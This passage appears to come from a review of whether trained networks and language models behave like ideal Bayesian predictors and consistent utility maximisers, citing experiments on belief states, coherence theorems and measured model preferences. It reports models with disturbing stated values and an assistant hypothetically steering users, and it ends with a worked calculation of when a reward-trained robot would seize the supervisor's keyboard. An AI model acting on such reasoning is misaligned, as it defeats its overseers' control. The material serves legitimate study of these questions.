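Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the ideal agent. To predict coin flips, an ideal agent only has to remember the numbers of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. The researchers could translate a trained network's state into the ideal agent's state with little error. The reverse translation sometimes failed, probably because the network also retained the order of the flips. Untrained networks often allowed similarly accurate translations into the ideal agent's state, which weakens the first result as evidence of similarity. This happens because a large random network tends to retain some information about all its inputs.

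Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. One of their examples is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next bit is random, because that pair occurs nowhere else in the cycle. An observer who sees 10 thinks the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, but they hold different beliefs about where the machine is in its cycle. As a result, the first is certain that the bit after that will be 0, while the second gives this a probability of one quarter.

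A network trained only to predict the next bit might discard this difference. Shai and colleagues tested this by training a transformer on a machine that prints two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether they were equal. An ideal observer of this machine can be in 36 states of belief, many of which lead to the same next prediction. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, to the ideal beliefs. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the ideal ones with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. So the network had kept information about bits beyond the next one. With another machine, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the same fractal appeared in the activations. *Beliefs in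 feedback* (2026) extends the result to data from two processes that influence each other, and recovers the beliefs about each with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

These maps show that a network contains the ideal beliefs, but not how it arrives at them. The ideal observer updates its belief after each symbol, starting from the belief it held after the previous one. A transformer processes all the symbols in its context in parallel, so it can't follow this procedure directly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) works out what updating looks like under this restriction and compares the result with trained networks. The networks' circuits depart from the unconstrained Bayesian ideal in ways that the constrained theory predicts.

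In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. If the training data are the outputs of random programs, the Bayesian with the lowest loss weights programs as Solomonoff's prior does. The researchers wrote a programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. Their proof that training leads to the ideal predictor assumes unlimited data, a network able to represent that predictor, and a learning algorithm able to find it. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

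Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for such data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a looser benchmark based on the length of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this benchmark, and larger networks did better. This shows that the networks had learned a lot, but not how far they were from Solomonoff's predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of that predictor's optimality properties. If that is right, the theorems about the ideal predictor don't apply to the networks, even if they predict well.

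For a simpler kind of data, in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, the ideal prediction is computable. The largest transformers and the largest recurrent networks matched it on sequences of 256 bits, the training length. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the recurrent networks did much better. An ideal Bayesian would only have benefited from the extra data. Two architectures can therefore both match the ideal throughout the training range and still behave very differently outside it.

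In all these experiments, the network behaves like a Bayesian when it processes a new sequence with its parameters fixed. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that gradient descent is itself Bayesian updating over the parameters. The distinction matters when a network was trained on only some of the tasks it might face, because its training then determines which prior it ends up with.

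### Memorising the tasks or learning the rule

A network trained on the box with two coins could be tested on a new coin that lands heads 70% of the time. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a Bayesian that knows what was in the box would predict heads with probability 69%, and one that considers every bias equally likely would predict 67%, so at first the two are hard to tell apart. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the first predicts 80%, because its prior includes only the fair coin and the 80% coin, and the 80% coin fits the data much better. The second predicts 70%.

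The argument from loss favours the first predictor, the ideal one for the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that networks don't always learn it. Each of their tasks was a hidden list of eight numbers. The network saw examples, each with eight inputs and an output, and had to predict the next output. Each output was the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus noise. The Bayesian for the training tasks averages over the lists used in training, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The Bayesian for all possible lists uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method that can also handle lists that weren't used in training.

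With up to about 64 training tasks, the network did as well as the first Bayesian on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Further training on the same tasks made the network more like the Bayesian for those tasks when their number was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when it was above. Above the threshold, the network could solve new tasks nearly perfectly, but it had a higher training loss than the Bayesian for its training tasks.

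To test whether the network had simply memorised the training tasks imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian predictor that had a blurred memory of those tasks. They tuned the blur to give the best performance on new tasks, but the network still did better. They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning.

Wurgaft and colleagues tried to explain why a network ends up with one strategy or the other. They trained transformers on three problems: the regression problem, a classification problem, and predicting the next ball from an urn after seeing earlier ones. For each problem, they varied the number of training tasks, $D$, and the amount of training, $N$. They call the Bayesian for the training tasks the memorising predictor, $M$, and the Bayesian for all possible tasks the generalising predictor, $G$. Outside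 a transitional zone, each network behaved much like one of these two predictors. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks first came to resemble the generalising predictor and then, with more training, the memorising one.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade between accuracy and complexity. The memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training data, but a program for it has to contain the list of tasks, so it becomes longer as tasks are added. They treat training as if it were updating the odds between the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

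$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors. True complexity, the length of the shortest program, is uncomputable, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how the particular network learns, and the researchers fitted them to its behaviour. The network's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two Bayesian predictions:

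$$\sigma(\eta)\,M + \bigl(1-\sigma(\eta)\bigr)\,G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is one half, $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 1, and the complexity term is 100. At $N = 8{,}100$ the first term is 90, so $\eta$ is −10 and the memorising predictor has a weight of less than one in 10,000. The two predictors have equal weight at $N = 10{,}000$. By $N = 12{,}100$, $\eta$ is +10 and the network has almost completely switched to memorising. If extra tasks doubled the complexity term, the switch would come at $N = 40{,}000$. If they also halved the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, the switch would come at $N = 160{,}000$.

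With only three fitted numbers for all the checkpoints of 11 training runs, the formula predicted the networks' outputs well, both in the conditions used for fitting and in others. Across 72 sets of results with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, the average $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression. The average rank correlation was also 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. The researchers confirmed that the switch is abrupt and that the time until the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, although the last two switches they observed did not occur at the predicted times.

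Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute part of the earlier result. Raventós and colleagues believed that above the threshold a network only moves closer to the generalising predictor, and they saw no reversal when they trained a small network for two million steps. But in the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. They argue that the apparent threshold is the number of tasks at which the switch to memorising takes longer than anyone has trained. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors make nearly the same predictions, the time before the switch can become practically infinite.

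This work supports the ideal in one respect. Both predictors in the formula are ideal Bayesians, and the researchers could describe the networks' behaviour so compactly only because they could calculate what each would predict. But the ideal doesn't determine which of the two a network will follow. An unbounded agent with the training mix as its prior would memorise from the beginning. The formula predicts the delay only because it includes two limits of real networks, a penalty on complexity and slow use of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds would grow in proportion to $N$, but here they grow as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so with $\alpha$ at one half, 10,000 units of training count as only 100. When the researchers removed these limits, the formula no longer worked. The formula is therefore closer to resource rationality than to the unbounded ideal as an account of what a network will do.

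The formula takes its form from Solomonoff's prior, which also penalises program length, but its exponent $\beta$ depends on the network. The exponent falls as the network gets wider, so wider networks memorise more. Extra capacity therefore brings a network closer to the Bayesian for its training tasks and can make it worse at new ones. Anyone who expects larger networks to approach a single ideal needs to say which of these two Bayesians they mean.

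Like resource-rational accounts of people, the bounded account needs separate evidence for its assumptions, and nobody measured $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ independently. Its predictions for conditions outside the fitted set are a good answer to this worry, but they cover only small networks, sequences like those in training, and problems with two known candidate strategies. For a language model trained on much of the internet, nobody can write out the candidate strategies or list the tasks.

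### A test that doesn't need the prior

Since nobody knows a language model's prior, researchers need a way to recognise Bayesian behaviour without it. The coin with an unknown bias provides one. After 7 heads in 10 flips, an ideal predictor with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the next flip is heads, its prediction will rise to 9/13, and if it is tails, its prediction will fall to 8/13. The average of these, weighted by how likely the predictor considers each flip, is

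$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac{26}{39} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So new evidence will probably change the prediction, but the average change is zero under the predictor's own probabilities. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The property holds for any prior over the coin's bias. With the box of two coins, the first prediction is 65%, and it moves to 68.5% after heads or 58.6% after tails. Weighted by the predicted chances of heads and tails, these average 65%.

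To apply the test, a researcher shows a model some flips, lets it generate more, and checks whether its average prediction drifts. If it does, the model's predictions have shifted because of data it generated itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model fails the test, the generated results can make the drug look better or worse without any new evidence about it.

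The test can detect inconsistent predictions, but a model with a bad prior can pass it and still predict badly. For example, a predictor that always gives heads a 50% probability passes perfectly, because it behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian in the models they tested, which dated from 2023 and earlier and included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models were given 50 real coin flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent when the models generated 100 flips instead of 25. In one test with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with written records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

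That conclusion may be too strong. The test assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is true of coin flips but not of text in general. A model might reasonably give some probability to the list of flips ending and something else beginning. Falck and colleagues themselves note that small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the task at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore put more weight on the short runs, in which the coin results were mostly consistent with the ideal. A model that reasons as a Bayesian about text in general could still fail this test, though the failure matters to someone who wants to use the model to complete a trial, whatever its cause.

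Later work applies the same idea to a model's opinions. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's initial confidence in a claim predicts how that confidence will change as the model reasons. A Bayesian's initial confidence wouldn't predict the change, because it would already account for any change that could be foreseen. A model that regularly becomes more confident in its initial view is entrenching that view instead of responding to evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the idea to the sequence of answers a model generates.

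### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments distinguish the prior from the updating. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that language models update much as a Bayesian would in simple cases, and suggests that poor priors may explain their errors in harder ones. A predictor with a bad prior can seem to reason badly even if it updates perfectly. For example, if its prior were equivalent to having already seen 18 heads and 2 tails, it would still give heads a 70% chance after seeing 3 heads in 10 real flips.

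Larger and more capable language models seem to update their credences more consistently with Bayes' rule, at least before the later stages of training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this pattern in models from five families that had only been pretrained.

Models trained to follow instructions match the Bayesian ideal less closely. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven of them, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, 100 coin flips one at a time and compared their predictions with the $(h+1)/(n+2)$ formula. The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the ideal prediction is 74.5%. Predictions therefore don't necessarily get steadily closer to the ideal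 as models get larger, even though larger models tell biased coins apart more clearly.

In a second test, the models saw film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types and had to predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. An ideal Bayesian averages the predictions for each type, weighted by how probable it thinks that type is, so its predictions would improve as it got better at identifying the type. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the ideal predictor, because they received only average ratings for each type while it had the full distributions. Samanta and colleagues also had models judge who was at fault in a social conflict. Models favoured the person describing the conflict more when they talked with that person than when they only read the same evidence.

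Later stages of training may explain part of the contrast between these two sets of results. The argument from loss applies to pretraining, but a stage that rewards helpful answers no longer pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. Falck and colleagues suggested the same explanation when GPT-3 passed more of their coin tests than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been through instruction training. This remains a conjecture because none of these studies compared the same models before and after that training.

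Models that write out their reasoning can also reach Bayesian answers by doing the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with a game of twenty questions and with invented worlds of proteins. In the protein worlds, a model chose experiments to identify an unknown protein and updated its probabilities for each class after every result. Each world had newly invented names and random probabilities, so no model could remember the answer from its training. Without reasoning, models broke Bayes' rule. Recent models with reasoning calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers for which no exact formula exists.

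Extra computation clearly brings these models closer to the ideal, as a defender of unbounded agents would hope, on problems where the model is given the prior and the probability of each result and has to update its beliefs. A model could do this well and still hold inconsistent opinions on other subjects. Filbry and colleagues therefore also asked models for the probabilities of related future events, sometimes together and sometimes in separate conversations, and looked for sets of bets that would lose money whatever happened. This tests whether a model's opinions are consistent when nobody has set out the calculation for it.

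## Whether capable systems become consistent maximisers

Inconsistent beliefs can lead an agent to accept bets that lose money whatever happens, and inconsistent preferences can lead it to accept trades that do the same. The best-known argument that capable AI systems will come to resemble the ideal agent is based on these losses. According to this argument, training and competition will remove inconsistency because it causes such losses, and a system without it acts as if it maximised expected utility. If the argument works, we can predict something about very capable systems without knowing how they were built.

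### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and 100 pence, and a trader offers it three swaps.

| Swap | Agent gives | Agent gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 1p | Banana | 99p |
| 2 | Banana and 1p | Carrot | 98p |
| 3 | Carrot and 1p | Apple | 97p |

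The agent wanted every swap, but it now has the apple it started with and three pence less. After 33 rounds it would have an apple and one penny. If it stopped preferring apples to carrots, it would keep the carrot after the second swap and the pump would stop.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses these trades as an example of preferences that break transitivity, one of four conditions in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Transitivity requires an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. The other three conditions are:

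- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can describe it as maximising expected utility.

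Bales traces the argument about AI to Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and divides it into three claims. The first is that an agent that breaks any of the conditions is open to a sure loss. The second is that very capable AI systems won't be open to such losses, because developers work hard to make their systems competent, abandon the weaker ones and use AI to improve the rest. The third is that knowing a system acts like a maximiser helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three as they stand, though he thinks weaker versions may be true.

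The second claim resembles Friedman's argument that competition leaves only firms that act like profit-maximisers. Both are limited because selection removes a weakness only if it hurts performance during selection. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones survived training because the copies of itself it played against hardly ever exploited it.

### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that anyone has proved the first claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four conditions with expected utility, but it doesn't concern losing money. The betting arguments for probability theory do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy does better in some circumstances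 and worse in none. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments do connect preferences with losses, but they depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent must choose between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album, and prefers neither. We can test whether it is indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would then choose the egg. If the agent still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would have to be worth exactly as much as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar.

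An agent with a gap in its preferences seems open to a money pump. It starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences either, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

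The policy would help the fruit trader less easily, because after giving up its apple for a banana, the trader would have to refuse the carrot, which it prefers to the banana. Money pumps are therefore still a good argument against circular preferences. But preferences that aren't circular can still have gaps, and an agent whose preferences have gaps isn't an expected utility maximiser. Thornley adds that the most careful set of money pumps, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, relies on completeness to support the other three conditions, so without completeness those conditions lose that support too.

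A defender of the argument replied below Thornley's post that hardly anyone had claimed so much. The defender said it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that meets the conditions except in one situation that never comes up, and that such a system would raise the same concerns. The defender also challenged Thornley to describe an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent that isn't a maximiser will choose badly in at least *one* possible situation. He seems right that no theorem establishes this, but his point doesn't answer the defender's challenge, which is about what developers are likely to build.

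Bales identifies a different problem with the first claim: nobody has constructed a money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some catastrophe, whether 10% or one in a billion. Paying may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss overall.

### Whether consistency is worth the cost

A capable system might reasonably leave itself open to a money pump. Bales points out that a money pump does no harm until somebody exploits it, which requires knowing the agent's preferences and having the right goods to trade. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Presumably boards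 keep voting because nobody exploits these circles or because voting has other advantages.

People usually lose money to fraudsters or better-informed traders, and a perfectly consistent agent can too. Improving an AI system's understanding of finance may therefore do more good than removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

Consistency also takes computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that choices meeting the conditions can be computed quickly for certain simple utility functions, but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of the harder functions must either maximise it only approximately or meet the conditions by giving up its original goals. The best program for a limited machine may therefore be inconsistent, just as the best program in the earlier example, where tasks arrived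 every two seconds, was an unreliable shortcut.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than Thornley and argue that rational agents don't need complete preferences. Many decision theorists require only that any gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled in consistently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these gaps may be useful in AI systems intended as tools. Suppose an assistant typically earns 0.9 points on an easy request and 0.5 on a hard one, and maximises its total over all requests. It would gain 4 points by persuading its user to make ten easy requests instead of ten hard ones. If it had no preference between easy and hard requests, it could still do its best on each without an incentive to steer the user.

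Defenders can make the weaker claim that systems face pressure to become more consistent, even if they never become fully consistent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that this pressure is real. Bales also accepts that exploitation may push AI systems closer to the ideal, especially in common situations and in those where others would take advantage of them. Yudkowsky similarly suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently optimised agent would *appear* consistent to people, because they couldn't find its remaining inconsistencies. The weaker claim is plausible, but it supports predictions only about the situations in which systems have faced this pressure.

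### How any behaviour can maximise utility

The third claim was that knowing a system is a maximiser helps us predict it. Bales objects that we can describe any behaviour as maximising something. The fruit trader may prefer a banana to an apple at the first swap, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. These preferences are not circular, because each applies to a different swap. More generally, whatever an agent does is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history that occurs and 0 to every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an agent that does nothing can count as a maximiser.

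Thornley's claim that an agent with preferential gaps can't be a maximiser doesn't contradict Bales, because the two count different things as outcomes. Thornley's outcomes are things like eggs and albums, while Bales allows an outcome to include when and how the agent got the egg. If outcomes can be whole histories, the claim that capable systems maximise expected utility is always true, so it makes a real prediction, which may be false, only when outcomes are simple.

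To make the claim informative again, defenders have to restrict what utility can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers agents whose values depend only on the state of the world at some final time. Under that restriction, the fruit trader gets no utility from a banana it held briefly. If it knew which swaps were coming, it chose to finish with an apple and 97p when it could have finished with an apple and 100p. A utility function over final states fits that choice only if it ranks 97p above 100p. If the trader would then accept 3p as a gift, no such function fits all its choices.

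However, the restriction has to be true of the system. Many people care about how they reach an outcome, such as whether they kept a promise, and a trained network might too. Bales concludes that we need substantial knowledge of what advanced systems will value before we can learn much about them from expected utility theory, and that this knowledge may be more useful than the theory. Current systems are one place to look for it.

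### Asking language models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for some inconsistency, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

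$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better and had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. On open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems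 emerge as models grow. Some of these values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

These results are the best direct evidence that capability brings consistency, but the method can't detect a preferential gap because it forces the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues treat firmer choices as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares two scales for valuing lives in different countries. The scale without a neutral point produced a clear ranking of countries, while the scale with one produced more even scores. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they preferred the options equally or that the choice depended on something. These answers made up 48.2% to 100% of their stated preferences. Some may reflect a trained habit of avoiding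 controversy, but forced choices clearly make preferences look firmer than they do when models have other ways to answer.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test that resembles adding a dollar to the egg. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

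| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the more attractive one 97.3% of the time, but they didn't apply that ranking consistently elsewhere. The largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than the middle one, with or without reasoning. Reasoning helped most models, as it helped with Bayesian updating, but it made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less consistent.

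The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. If a model had a 50% chance of choosing either of two neighbouring versions, the better one would score lower in 44% of cases by luck alone. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choices were close to unanimous, which limits this problem but creates another, because a model that never chooses an outcome in any version passes automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest share of comparisons with a clear trend (58%), so some of its apparent consistency may be indifference to the changes.

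In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices between outcomes while the models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no specified task. The models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks (average correlation 0.96), but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

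Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings also varied the most between tasks, while those of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, varied the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this result is the opposite of what the argument from exploitation would lead us to expect.

We could still describe Claude as a maximiser by giving it a different utility for each outcome in each task, just as we could give the fruit trader a different utility for bananas at each swap. But then, as with the trader, utilities measured in one task would no longer predict choices in another. The evidence supports using a utility function to predict that a model will rank saving a life above receiving money, but not to predict how many lives the model would trade for a given sum.

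### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined what models do when they fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake repeatedly, while a "hot mess" should fail differently each time. To separate the two, they ran the same model on the same question many times and divided its average error into two parts:

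$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance over all questions}}{\text{total error over all questions}}$$

Incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all its error comes from variation between them. It doesn't measure whether the model's preferences are consistent, so it isn't the opposite of coherence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

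The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All date from the first half of 2025. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and safety, with questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

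The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so this might only reflect difficulty. To check, the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length for that question, and split the attempts at each software task by number of actions in the same way. Models were about equally successful in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

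Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy general knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models also tended to have higher error-incoherence on hard questions, but Llama 3 was an exception on general knowledge. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

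The researchers also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but their bias (systematic error) fell much faster with size than their variance (inconsistency).

Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed about the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

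These results are easy to misread because error-incoherence is a proportion. The invented numbers below show how a larger model might compare with a smaller one.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Larger | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 70% |
| Larger, averaging seven answers | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25% |

The larger model is more consistent overall, since its answers vary only about a third as much as the smaller model's. Its error-incoherence is higher because the mix of its remaining errors is different.

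On the software tasks, part of this effect follows from the definition of error-incoherence. Suppose a model's code passes a test with probability $p$. The error is then $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is exactly $p$. If the model improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time, its error-incoherence on that test has to rise from 50% to 90%. The definition can't explain the results for reasoning length, since models succeeded about equally often in longer and shorter attempts at the same task. But because of it, a rise in error-incoherence with capability is only weak evidence that capable systems are becoming less like the ideal.

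Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This fits their results as a claim about which failures are more common. But the danger from a consistent wrong goal depends on how often a system has one and what it can do to pursue it, and neither can be inferred from the share of errors that are inconsistent. The measure also doesn't detect goals, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer may just be ignorant, and an ideal poker player varies its bets while pursuing the same goal in every hand.

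The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Hardly any possible systems of this kind would act as optimisers of a fixed goal. That would be strong evidence about a system picked at random, which a trained system is not. Hägele and colleagues say only that making a system into an optimiser takes considerable effort.

They also name an important exception to their conclusion. They believe the training objective in their tasks more or less matched what people wanted. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model may become better and more reliable at producing it. The model would then depart less from its training objective, variance would shrink, and most of the remaining error would be consistent.

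## Whether systems trained on reward pursue reward and power

AIXI maximises reward by definition, and developers train robots, game programs and language models with reward. If that training produces systems that pursue reward, the theory of AIXI-like agents predicts how the most capable of these systems will behave. In particular, it predicts that they will take control of whatever produces their reward.

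### Why a reward maximiser would take over its reward

Suppose a supervisor types in a score between 0 and 1 after each hour of a cleaning robot's work, and the robot usually gets 0.8. Its experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that clean rooms produce the reward and the hypothesis that the reward is whatever number is entered on the keyboard. If the second hypothesis is true, the robot could take the keyboard and enter a 1 every hour.

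The robot can find out by trying. Suppose it gives up ten hours' reward, or 8 points, to make an attempt, and expects to run for another 100,000 hours. Success would add 0.2 points an hour, or 20,000 in total. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 8/20,000, or one in 2,500.

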